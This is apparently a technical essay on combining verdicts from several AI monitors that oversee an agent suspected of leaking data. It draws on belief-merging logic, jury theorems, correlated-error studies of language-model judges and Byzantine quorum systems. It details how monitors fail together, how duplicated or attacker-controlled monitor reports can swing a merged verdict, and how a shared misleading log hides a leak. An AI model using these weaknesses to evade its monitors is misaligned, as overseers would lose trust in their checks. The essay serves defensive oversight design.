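C's contradiction adds 1 to every world's total, so it doesn't change their ranking. C's statement ¬h still counts, and the result is e ∨ ¬a, as it was when C was consistent. Graded distributed belief behaves similarly because it also counts statements one by one, but there the contradiction raises the degree of disagreement.

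In an example from the same paper, four sources disagree about p and q. Only one of them mentions r, and that source contradicts itself about p and q. Ordinary merging by Hamming distance and the sum leaves r open, although no source disputes it. Combination, which finds the largest consistent sets of statements, accepts r but leaves p open, even though three of the four sources report p. The operator in the table accepts p, q and r.

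This makes the wording of a report matter again, so IC3 fails, and IC4 usually fails too. One version with drastic distance satisfies all nine postulates by taking the largest distance in the first step instead of the sum. But in every world, at least one statement in a contradictory report is false, so every world is at distance 1 from the report, and the report again has no effect.

As with the dissenting vaccine expert, keeping the rest of a contradictory report makes sense only if the monitor's mistake was an isolated one.

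Other logics represent contradictory beliefs without trying to pool them. In *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, Gutsche (2026) gives each agent a belief base and a function that returns what that agent can infer from it, which may be less than what follows logically. Gutsche's example is someone who pays €10 a month for a 50% discount, spends €100 a year at the reduced prices, and believes that the subscription saves money. The subscription costs €120 a year and saves €100, but someone who never does the sum can hold all these beliefs without also believing everything else. Gutsche shows that standard possible-worlds models represent exactly the agents who draw every logical consequence, which no language model does. The paper leaves the question of how such inconsistency-tolerant agents should revise their beliefs to future work.

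### How steady are a language model's answers?

A monitor can also contradict itself between runs, giving different verdicts on the same session. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this for language-model judges on two benchmarks. On JudgeBench, single runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 matched the judge's own majority verdict 97% to 99% of the time. When the study swapped the order of the two answers being compared, which should make no difference, the verdict changed on about 2% of items for Gemini and Claude and on 10.5% for GPT-5.4. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time but changed its verdict on 36.7% of items after the swap.

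Identical repeats therefore miss much of the problem. *Jagged Judges* (2026) proposes a broader test with ten identical runs, ten runs that each add a different random string to the instructions, and a run in each order. None of these changes carries information, so the variation across the runs gives a baseline. A company could run this test on C before treating a change in its verdict as a response to new evidence.

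A judge that gives consistent ratings may still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models rated each response three times. One gave identical ratings on 97.3% of items and the other on 92.3%, but the more consistent model agreed less well with human ratings.

The largest study here, Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course. Each person put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models and question sets.

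The table shows how much high agreement (at least 80%) reduced the error rate on GPQA. The Claude figures come from a smaller check of 48 questions with ten answers each.

| Model | Most common answer wrong, all questions | Most common answer wrong, high agreement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

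High agreement among GPT-4.1's answers was almost useless for telling whether they were correct. The model reached high agreement on 77% of the questions, including many it got wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every person who asked. Some of this consistency was unrelated to content, since the models chose option D too rarely regardless of which answer was listed there.

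GPT-4.1 is an old model, it answered without reasoning first, and a few of the questions may have wrong answer keys, so these error rates are weak evidence about a current monitor. Caution is still warranted because repetition removes only a model's random variation.

Disagreement between runs is more useful because it suggests that the model is unsure. If C returns ¬h twice and h once, the company can record a single report of ¬h, so as to count C only once, and store the two-to-one split with it.

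### When the true state breaks the rule

IC0 requires every merged result to satisfy μ, so if the actual world violates μ, no IC operator can return it, no matter how good the monitors are.

Suppose an attacker steals a manager's password, approves a transfer in the manager's name and sends customer data to an outside server. Data left the company, the permission table lists the transfer as authorised, and there was a harmful leak. The actual state is (1,1,1), which μ forbids, because μ allows a harmful leak only if the transfer was not authorised.

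Suppose all three monitors are right, with A reporting e, B reporting a and C reporting h. The Hamming sums for w1 to w4 are 1, 1, 3 and 2, so merging keeps w1 and w2. The company concludes that data left, and that either the report of approval or the report of a leak is wrong. If another monitor reads the permission table and also correctly reports a, the sums for w1 and w2 become 2 and 1. Merging then returns only w2, an authorised transfer with no leak, so the extra correct report makes the company miss a real leak that it had previously left undecided.

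Cautious distributed belief has the same problem if the model contains only worlds that satisfy μ. If the model contains all eight combinations, the three reports are consistent and even standard distributed belief gives the right answer, (1,1,1).

The company can therefore check by merging the reports once with μ and once without it. If the reports are consistent only without μ, a report or the rule is wrong. The company can't tell which from this check, because the original reports e, ¬a and ¬h also conflict only under μ, and in that case a monitor may well be at fault. But if reliable monitors keep reporting e, a and h together in session after session, the company should suspect the rule.

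A weaker rule would avoid the miss. A and B together imply the alarm using only one direction of μ, (e ∧ ¬a) → h, which means that if data left without authorisation, there was a harmful leak. This rule forbids only (1,0,0). It leaves the original result for A, B and C unchanged and lets merging return (1,1,1) in the stolen-password case. However, an authorised transfer no longer implies that there was no harmful leak, so more cases remain undecided.

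The company could also enter μ as one more report instead of a constraint. In the stolen-password case with three monitors, (1,1,1) then ties with w1 and w2, so the true state at least remains possible. A and B's reports alone would still imply a leak, because they are consistent with μ. But if C then reports ¬h, the combination (1,0,0), which μ was meant to exclude, also remains possible.

### Applying the rule before merging

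Another objection to μ is that ordinary merging applies it too late. Konieczny, Marquis and Schwind describe a room with two switches and a bulb that is lit only when both switches are in the same position. The bulb is lit. One source reports that the first switch is off, and another reports that both are on. Merging by the sum of Hamming distances selects "both on", because that state is only one switch away from a state the first report allows. But in that allowed state the first switch is off and the second is on, which is impossible while the bulb is lit. Applying μ to the first report before merging changes it to "both off". The two states "both on" and "both off" then have the same total distance from the reports, so merging leaves both open.

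They propose that impossible worlds should have no influence, so merging the original reports should give the same result as merging K1 ∧ μ, K2 ∧ μ and so on. In a longer version of the paper (2018), Schwind, Konieczny and Marquis argue that this suits constraints that express physical laws or follow from how someone chose to encode the facts. A source may leave out such laws because they are common sense.

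In the leak example, applying μ first removes (1,0,0) from C's report, along with every other forbidden combination. This changes the Hamming distances.

| World | To A: {w1, w2} | To B: {w1, w3} | To C: {w2, w3, w4} | Sum | Sorted for leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: a leak | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| w2: data left, with authorisation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| w3: no data left, no authorisation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
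| w4: authorised, but no data left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |

All four sums are now 2, so merging by the sum adds nothing to μ. Leximax does worse, because it selects only w4, in which two of the three monitors, A and B, are wrong. The merged conclusion is then that there was no leak. Leximax selects w4 because w4 is one step from w2, which A leaves open, and one step from w3, which B leaves open.

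The Hamming sum also no longer satisfies postulate IC7 when μ is applied first, because changing the rule also changes the reports. Suppose the company learns that w2 is not the actual world. Deleting w2 from the old result leaves w1, w3 and w4, but merging again with w2 ruled out gives only w1 and w3.

Drastic distance avoids all these problems. It depends only on whether a report leaves a given world open, and removing forbidden worlds from a report doesn't change which permitted worlds it leaves open. Merging A, B and C by drastic distance gives e ∨ ¬a whether or not the forbidden worlds are removed.

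A report that conflicts with μ outright is also a problem, because applying μ to it leaves no worlds. Konieczny and colleagues consider two ways to repair such a report. Repairing each of its worlds separately, which logicians call update, is incompatible with IC0, IC1 and IC2. Repairing the report as a whole, called revision, is compatible with the postulates only if it replaces the report with μ itself. That replacement leaves every permitted world open, so the monitor that sent the report again has no influence.

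In the stolen-password case, applying μ first would discard a completely correct report, (1,1,1). Ordinary merging by Hamming distance would at least use the part about the transfer, because w1 and w2, where data left, are closer to this report than w3 and w4. The proposal is therefore sound for rules that hold by logic or physics, but risky for a rule like μ, which describes how leaks usually happen.

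### Correct reports about different times or questions

Two monitors can also conflict when both are right. Suppose B reads the permission table at 14:00, when nobody has approved the transfer, and reports ¬a. A manager approves it at 14:05. Monitor D reads the table at 14:06 and reports a. The agent uploads the file at 14:10, and A reports e. The true account is w2, an authorised transfer, but the Hamming sums for w1 to w4 are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so merging cannot decide between w2 and w1, a leak.

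The company can fix this by giving each fact a time. "Authorised at 14:00" and "authorised at 14:06" are different statements, so B and D no longer conflict, and μ should refer to authorisation at the moment of the upload. The company also has to assume that nobody withdrew the approval between 14:06 and 14:10. Hu and colleagues build such assumptions into their account of group belief, which represents the group's view as a sequence of complete states instead of a single one. Using a sequence is safer than trusting the newest reading. If the manager had approved the transfer at 14:15, after the upload, the newest reading would be "authorised" and the company would miss the leak.

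Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe another family, confluence operators, for situations that may still change or that nobody knows exactly. These operators take one world from each report and merge them, do this for every possible combination, and keep all the results. For A, B and C with the Hamming sum, they leave all four worlds open. That may be reasonable while a session is still running, but it does not help a reviewer who needs to know what happened.

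Monitors may also use the same letter to mean different things. The company may use h for a harmful data leak, while C uses it for intended harm. If an agent causes a harmful leak by accident, the company's h and C's "no harm" are both true, but a merging operator treats them as contradictory.

Shared written instructions reduce this problem but do not remove it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gave six language models the same inputs and found that how much they disagreed depended on the safety criterion. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of the same items. Adding irrelevant details to the safety policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Most of these verdicts changed from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the models took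 the official-looking details to mean a stricter policy.

Giving every monitor its own vocabulary would remove all such conflicts, but the reports would then have no logical connection, so A and B could not jointly imply a leak. The default-based operators in Konieczny and Pino Pérez's survey first rename each source's letters so that nothing conflicts, then assume that corresponding letters mean the same thing in as many cases as consistency allows. With μ as a shared rule, A, B and C become consistent if any one of their letters has a private meaning, so e ∨ ¬a is again what holds in every case. This method treats a misunderstanding and a mistake alike, and only someone who reads the monitors' instructions can tell which has occurred.

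### Recording "told true and told false"

A different approach is to record a contradiction and reason around it. In 1977, the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that answer questions using information from several sources. For each basic statement, the computer records whether any source has asserted it and whether any has denied it, so each statement has one of four values.

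| Value | Has a source asserted it? | Has a source denied it? |
|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no |
| False | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no |

Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. φ ∧ ψ counts as asserted if both parts do, and as denied if at least one part does. A conclusion follows from premises if it counts as asserted whenever they all do. An unrelated statement, such as the claim that the agent deleted the payroll database, does not follow from h and ¬h, because h can have the value "both" while the claim has the value "neither".

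The values also distinguish a claim that no monitor has mentioned from one that a monitor has denied. Before C reports, h has the value "neither", since no monitor has mentioned a leak. After C reports ¬h, the value is "false".

A and B's joint alarm needs an extra step in Belnap's logic, because h does not follow from e ∧ ¬a together with the conditional "either e ∧ ¬a is false, or h is true". If some source had also denied e, the conditional would count as asserted without any support for h. The company therefore has to turn μ into an instruction to the computer to count h as asserted when sources have asserted e and denied a. The reports of A, B and C then give h the value "both".

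That value preserves the alarm, C's objection and the conflict between them. It does not settle whether there was a leak or which monitor was wrong. It may also send a reviewer to the wrong place, because the computer still lists e as "true" and a as "false", as if nobody disputed them, although C's report can be correct only if A or B is wrong or μ is false. The merged result e ∨ ¬a is less specific about the conflict, but it leaves e and a open.

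Belnap's record handles the other faulty inputs well. If C asserts both e and ¬e, e gets the value "both" and C's ¬h stays in the record. In the stolen-password case, e, a and h are all "true", and the rule cannot erase any of them. The record handles reports from different times less well. If B denies authorisation at 14:00 and D asserts it at 14:06, a has the value "both" from then on, unless the company records the two times as separate statements.

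Like cautious and bold belief, the values do not depend on how many sources agree. The company also needs a policy for uploads when h has the value "both". Blocking whenever any source has asserted h would stop the transfer in the example, but a single faulty monitor could then stop any transfer.

Four values are also too few once such computers report to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes several computers that send their results to a server. If one sends "true" for a statement and another sends "both", none of the four values expresses that combination. The server needs 16 values to cover every combination, including the case where no computer has sent anything, and a server above it would need even more. A company with several layers of monitoring can avoid this by passing up the original reports instead of the values.

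## Does agreement between monitors count as evidence?

When two monitors give the same report, the second may confirm the first, or the same fault may have caused both reports. The reports are identical in either case. Belief merging counts the second report as confirmation, while cautious distributed belief ignores it. Neither method uses information about how the monitors produced their reports.

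### A copied report can decide the result

Under every IC merging operator, a copy of a report can break a tie. To prove this, suppose two reports, K1 and K2, each leave open only one world, and those worlds differ. Let the constraint μ permit only those two worlds, so that μ is K1 ∨ K2.

1. By IC0, merging K1 and K2 cannot leave any other world open, and by IC1 it must leave at least one. By IC4, the result is consistent with K1 if and only if it is consistent with K2, so it contains both worlds: Δμ({K1, K2}) ≡ K1 ∨ K2.
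2. By IC2, merging K2 alone gives Δμ({K2}) ≡ K2.
3. These two results have K2's world in common, so IC5 and IC6 require the merge of all three reports to leave exactly that world open: Δμ({K1, K2, K2}) ≡ K2.

K1 still loses even if the third report comes from a program that copies the second monitor's output. Konieczny and Pino Pérez count identical reports separately because different agents may hold the same beliefs, but a profile does not record whether they formed those beliefs independently. Everaere and colleagues showed that the statistical case for IC5 and IC6 assumes independent errors, but a copied report repeats every error in the original.

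In the leak example, merging A, B and C with the usual IC operators leaves w1, w2 and w3 possible. Steps 2 and 3 then determine what happens if the company runs some of the monitors twice.

| Monitors that run twice | Worlds left open | Was there a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| None | w1, w2, w3 | Undecided |
| A | w1, w2 | Undecided, but data left |
| B | w1, w3 | Undecided, but nobody authorised a transfer |
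| C | w2, w3 | No |
| A and B | w1 | Yes |
| A, B and C | w1, w2, w3 | Undecided |

Copying C changes the result from "undecided" to "no leak", and copying A and B changes it to "leak", although the company has learned nothing new about the transfer in either case. The last row is an example of homogeneity, the property that repeating the whole profile never changes the result. Haret and colleagues derive this property from the IC postulates.

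They derive two other properties that matter here. Under resolvability, if a result leaves several worlds open, one extra report can narrow it to any selection of them. This helps if the report comes from an engineer who has investigated the case. But an attacker who controls one additional monitor could have it report w2, and the group would conclude that someone had authorised the transfer.

Under self-agreement, adding the merged result to the profile as one more report does not change the result. A program that reports a summary of the other monitors therefore leaves the current result unchanged, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose two monitors report w3 and one reports w1, so that the sum of Hamming distances selects w3. The summariser adds another report of w3. If two more monitors now report w1, then w1 and w3 tie with three reports each. Without the summariser, w1 would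 have won by three to two.

A designer might want to forbid such effects with a postulate called majority independence, which makes repetition irrelevant:

Δμ(E1 ⊔ E2ⁿ) ≡ Δμ(E1 ⊔ E2) for every number n.

No IC merging operator satisfies it. The proof above gives a counterexample, with E1 = {K1}, E2 = {K2} and n = 2. Merging by the largest distance satisfies it, because repeating a number never changes the maximum, but this operator fails IC6.

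Cautious distributed belief also gives no extra weight to copied reports. *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* (Liberatore, 2022) defends this kind of caution for sources of unknown reliability. But cautious distributed belief gives no extra weight to independent confirmation either. If ten monitors read ten separately recorded network logs and all reported e, the group would still have no belief about whether data left.

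### Monitors can agree on a false account

When monitors disagree, copies of the same monitor can decide which verdict is accepted. A fault that the monitors share can do more damage, because it can prevent them from disagreeing at all.

Suppose w1 is the actual world, so there was a harmful leak, but the network log is out of date and does not show the upload. A and C both read this log, and A reports ¬e while C reports ¬h. B correctly reports ¬a. All three reports are true in w3, where no data left and nobody authorised a transfer, so IC2 requires every IC operator to return w3. Standard, cautious and bold distributed belief also return w3.

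None of the usual signs of conflict appears. The smallest total distance is 0, and the group does not boldly believe any statement together with its negation. In graded distributed belief, with degrees 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the group believes "no leak" with a strength of 3 and a disagreement of 0. When A reported correctly, the group believed there was a leak with a strength of only 1 and a disagreement of 1, so by these measures it is more confident when it is wrong.

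C makes the same mistake in both cases. In the original case, A's and B's correct reports contradict it, so a reviewer can see that something is wrong. In this case, A's mistake removes the contradiction. Comparing reports can expose an error only if other monitors are right about enough of the connected facts.

### What a shared cause does to miss rates

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. A majority misses it if exactly two do or all three do:

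3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have one shared cause, such as a log that lacks the relevant entries. This cause makes all the monitors miss the same 5% of dangerous actions. On the other 95%, they miss independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so each monitor's overall miss rate is still 10%.

| Outcome on a dangerous action | Independent misses | Half of misses from a shared cause |
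|---|---|---|
| One particular monitor misses | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of three misses | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three miss | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| A majority of seven misses | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Testing each monitor separately would not show which column applies, because the first row is the same in both. The difference is largest for a company that blocks an action whenever any monitor raises an alarm. It misses a danger only if all its monitors do, and with three monitors the shared cause makes that 50 times as frequent. Adding monitors with the same weakness cannot bring the rate of missed dangers below 5%.

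The shared cause also makes silence less reassuring. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and that each monitor independently raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions. If one monitor is silent, the chance of danger falls to about 1 in 9,500. If three monitors are silent and their misses are independent, it falls to about 1 in 860,000. With the shared cause, three silent monitors lower it only to about 1 in 17,000, so the second and third together cut the remaining risk by less than half.

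### Juries with the same evidence

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough group is almost certain to be right, provided its members err independently. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, replace this condition with one closer to courtroom practice, in which jurors all see the same evidence and may not look for more. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, that hair may mislead the whole jury, however large it is.

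In the classical model, the facts influence each vote directly. In Dietrich and List's model, the facts produce a body of evidence, and the votes depend on the facts only through that evidence. Jurors can still disagree, because one may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, while another may take it as a sign of guilt or not notice it. For each body of evidence e, the ideal vote f(e) is that of someone who interprets e as well as possible without knowing the facts. Each juror matches the ideal vote with a probability above one half, and the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence.

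The evidence is misleading if the ideal vote is wrong. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows,

P(the majority is correct) → P(the evidence is not misleading),

where both probabilities are conditional on the true state, guilty or innocent. The proof applies Condorcet's argument to the ideal vote in place of the truth. Given the evidence, the votes are independent and each is more likely than not to match f(e), so a large majority almost always matches it. The majority is then correct exactly when f(e) is.

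Suppose several monitors read the same log. In 5% of leaks, even an ideal reader of the log would conclude that there was no leak. Each monitor reaches the same conclusion as the ideal reader 90% of the time, so it detects 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of leaks.

| Number of monitors | Leaks a majority detects, same log | Leaks a majority detects, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
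| 3 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Very many | 95% | 100% |

Additional monitors help at first because they correct one another's misreadings of the log, but they cannot correct errors in the log itself. If the log also wrongly points to a leak in 5% of harmless cases, and 1 action in 1,000 is a leak, then the chance of a leak is only about 1.9% even after a unanimous alarm from an unlimited number of monitors. In the earlier calculation, three alarms with independent errors gave 85%, although each monitor was no better than this log.

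Discussion among the monitors does not remove the limit. Dietrich and List allow the body of evidence to include everything the jurors say to one another before voting, and the theorem then applies to this larger body of evidence. Discussion can raise the limit only if it makes the evidence less likely to mislead, for example when one monitor describes a record the others had not read.

The evidence may also be too thin to support a conclusion. Dietrich and List (2004) prove that if the standard of proof is high enough, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, if a company requires near-certainty before it blocks an action, monitors reading a sparse log may be unable to provide it, no matter how many there are.

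The classical theorem requires monitors to be both independent and competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) explain in *Jury Theorems* that narrowing the cases it covers does not rescue it, because each way of dividing up the cases tends to violate one of these conditions. Across all leaks, monitors may well be right more often than not, but a misleading log makes them err together. Among leaks with one particular log, the shared log no longer makes their errors correlated, but if that log is misleading, each monitor is probably wrong.

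A weaker assumption gives a more believable theorem. It allows a monitor's chance of being right to vary from case to case, but requires that a chance of, say, 70% be at least as common as 30%, and likewise for every other pair equally far above and below 50%. If the monitors are equally competent and their votes are independent within each case, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones. But if there are cases where each monitor is more likely to be wrong than right, reliability approaches a limit below 100% as the group grows.

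A majority vote can be less accurate than its best monitor when the monitors are not equally competent. If one monitor is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, even with fully independent errors, because the two weaker monitors can outvote the better one.

### How many votes is a group worth?

A single number can summarise how much shared errors cost a group. Suppose k monitors have equal error rates and the correlation between any two monitors' errors is φ, where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means that they always err together. (This φ is a number, unrelated to the statements φ in earlier sections.) If the errors of one monitor have variance σ², the variance of the group's average error is

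(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

An average over m uncorrelated monitors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

When the correlation φ is 0, all k votes count in full, and when it is 1, the whole group counts as one vote. For any φ above 0, the group's effective number of votes, m, approaches a ceiling of 1/φ as k grows. At φ = 0.1, nine monitors count as five votes, and the ceiling is ten. At φ = 0.4, nine monitors count as 2.1 votes, and the ceiling is 2.5.

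Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies this formula to nine language models and gets 2.2 effective votes from an average correlation of 0.39.

The formula is easy to misuse because effective votes measure how much an average varies, while a safety team usually cares more about the rare cases where every monitor fails. The three monitors with a shared cause have a correlation of 0.47 on dangerous actions, which makes them worth 1.5 votes, and a larger group of the same kind would be worth at most 2.1. That seems about as good as two independent monitors, which would both miss only 1% of dangerous actions if each missed 10%. But in the group with the shared cause, the monitors all miss the same action in 5% of dangerous cases, no matter how large the group is.

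The correlation between monitors' errors also needs to be estimated separately for dangerous and harmless actions. Suppose two monitors each miss half of all dangerous actions, independently, and never raise a false alarm. In a test set where half the actions are dangerous, their errors have a correlation of 0.33 because all the errors are on dangerous actions, even though the errors are independent once we know whether an action is dangerous.

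An average correlation can also hide which monitors are redundant. For example, if two of four monitors are identical and the others are unrelated to them and to each other, one pair has a correlation of 1 and the other five pairs have 0. The average is then 1/6, and the group is worth 2.7 votes. Removing one of the identical monitors raises this to 3, because the duplicate had been giving one monitor's errors double weight. To find such improvements, the company needs to know which monitors fail together.

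### Dependence does not always weaken evidence

It is rarely clear from the reports alone why monitors agree. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three arrangements that can produce the same agreement. Two doctors who give the same diagnosis may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had the same training. Similarly, two monitors may read the same log, see each other's reports, or run on the same underlying model. Each arrangement needs a different remedy. For example, adding a second log would not fix a weakness in a shared model.

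These arrangements also differ in what to expect when monitors disagree. If a second monitor sometimes copies the first, their agreement is weaker evidence. Their disagreement keeps its full weight, because the second monitor can't have been copying when its output differed.

Pilditch and colleagues stress that dependent evidence can be stronger than independent evidence. For example, when the quality of the instruments is unknown, repeated results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than single results from two. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a monitor is always right and a 90% chance that it is broken and raises alarms at random on 20% of its checks. One alarm each from two such monitors multiplies the odds of danger by 2.4. Two alarms from the same monitor, on separate checks of the same action, multiply them by 3.8. The second figure is higher because the repeated alarm is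 also evidence that the monitor works, since a broken one would probably not have raised a second alarm.

This reversal depends on the broken monitor's output varying at random between checks. Language models often repeat the same wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 did in Ding's study, and a repeated alarm from such a model shows little about whether the model works. So a company should expect this benefit only from monitors whose errors it knows vary at random.

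Dependence can also help when one monitor builds on another's work. If monitor D reads A's report on one log and then examines a second log, D's report can reflect both logs, whereas an independent monitor's would reflect only one. Adding A's report to D's afterwards would wrongly count the first log twice.

With a few monitors and a known flow of information, a Bayesian network can calculate how much their agreement counts as evidence. The network is a diagram of which variables influence which others, with a probability table for each variable. It cannot contain loops, and Pilditch and colleagues argue that existing networks cannot properly represent groups whose members exchange messages. A company can avoid part of this difficulty by storing each monitor's report before the monitors start a discussion.

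### Listing the monitors that may fail together

Estimating correlations takes a lot of data, especially for rare disasters. Distributed computing, the study of systems that run on many machines, offers a method that needs no probabilities. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, consider a value that several servers store, some of which may be faulty. A faulty server may return anything, including a false value that it has coordinated with other faulty servers. (Computer scientists call such failures Byzantine.)

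The designer lists sets of servers, assuming that all the servers faulty at any one time belong to a single listed set. The simplest list contains every set of f servers, for some number f, but the sets can also reflect known common causes of faults. Malkhi and Reiter mention servers in the same place, under the same administration, or with the same hardware and software. Someone reading the value rejects an answer if the servers that gave it all belong to one listed set, since they could all be faulty. Any other answer comes from at least one correct server.

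Suppose four monitors, P, Q, R and S, each return a verdict on whether there was a leak. P and Q read the same log, while R and S each have a separate source. Grouping the monitors by source gives {P, Q}, {R} and {S}. A verdict counts only if monitors from at least two of these groups return it.

| Backers of a verdict | Accept it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | No | The shared log could have misled both |
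| P and R | Yes | No listed set contains both |
| R and S | Yes | No listed set contains both |
| S alone | No | S could be faulty |

If P and Q report a leak and R and S report none, an ordinary vote is tied, but this rule accepts "no leak". If P and R report a leak and Q and S report none, both verdicts qualify. Under the assumption behind the list, at least one monitor on each side would then be correct. That is impossible, so the company knows that its list is wrong.

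Such a rule is useful only if it always accepts the true verdict. If every monitor answers, this requires that no two listed sets together contain all the monitors. Otherwise, every monitor in one set could be faulty while all the correct monitors belong to the other, and the rule would reject the true verdict. The listed sets for the four monitors meet this condition.

The condition is stricter if the company has to decide before every monitor has answered. One listed set could be slow while another is faulty, so no three listed sets may together contain all the monitors. P, Q, R and S don't meet this condition. If R is slow and S is wrong, only P and Q give the true verdict, and the rule rejects it. Adding a fifth monitor with its own source would satisfy the condition.

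Malkhi and Reiter's own setting is stricter still, because a writer may finish without hearing from one set of servers, and a later reader may finish without hearing from another. A suitable system exists if and only if no four listed sets together contain all the servers. If any f servers may fail, there must be more than 4f servers in total. For digitally signed data, which a faulty server can withhold but cannot alter undetected, the condition is that no three listed sets together contain all the servers, so more than 3f servers are enough.

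They also point out that an attacker could use the list to choose which combinations of servers to target. Readers who don't know the list can only choose the most common answer, and tolerating any f failures then requires at least 5f servers.

Unlike a correct server, which always returns the right value, a monitor in good working order still makes mistakes. Suppose P and Q always err together and the three sources are otherwise independent, each with a 10% miss rate. The rule then wrongly accepts "no leak" for 2.8% of leaks, the same rate as a majority of three independent monitors. The rule removes the extra weight of the shared log, but R and S can still be wrong together by chance.

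The list can also become too long to be useful. If P, Q and R all run on the same language model, the company should list {P, Q, R}. This set and {S} together contain all four monitors, so no rule of this kind can guarantee a true verdict. If S is faulty, the rule rejects the other three even when they are right. Adding a second monitor unrelated to the language model, such as a rule program with its own records, would help, but adding a fourth that runs on the same model would not.

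Monitors A, B and C report on different facts, and the conclusion that there was a leak (h) depends on both e and ¬a, so it is not enough for only one of A and B to be right. The company should therefore apply the rule to e and ¬a separately, then use μ to deduce h. Suppose A′ reads a separately recorded firewall log and also reports e, while B′ reads the managers' emails and also reports ¬a. If no listed set contains both A and A′ or both B and B′, the rule accepts e and ¬a, and h follows. The rule rejects ¬h because only C reports it.

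The same method catches the failure that produced no conflict. With the outdated log, A's report of ¬e implies that there was no leak, and C reports this directly. But A and C both relied on that log, so {A, C} is on the list and the rule rejects their agreement. Every other pooling method gave the verdict that there was no leak. Under this rule, the company has no accepted verdict and a reason to check the log. This works only if someone knew that C used the log and put the pair on the list.

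## How independent are the errors of AI monitors?

Agreement between monitors is weak evidence that they are right if they tend to be wrong on the same cases. Engineers ran into this problem with software and aircraft long before anyone used language models as monitors.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of a popular method for making software reliable, in which several people write the same program separately and the majority output is used. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, but on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, far more often than if their errors had been independent. Some programmers had made the same mistake in reasoning, while others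 had made different mistakes that caused failures only on the same difficult inputs.

On a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich in 2014, two of the three sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air froze at nearly the same reading. The flight computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. The automatic stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

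### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies might fail together because they have similar training or because some cases are hard for all of them. In the broadest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The table shows how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

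| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random wrong answers are a weak baseline, because even models with nothing in common would tend to pick the same tempting wrong option. But Kim and colleagues also found that some pairs of models agreed more than others. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no published connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

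This measure is no use for yes-or-no verdicts, since two monitors that are both wrong about such a question must have given the same answer. What matters there is how often both are wrong on the same case, and whether this is more than their error rates would lead one to expect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that works for both kinds of question:

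similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them, almost always because both are right. If two models with those accuracies agree on 90% instead, their similarity is 0.46, on a scale where independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are almost undecided count as similar even if they choose different answers.

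Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The study cannot establish the cause, and it covers only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

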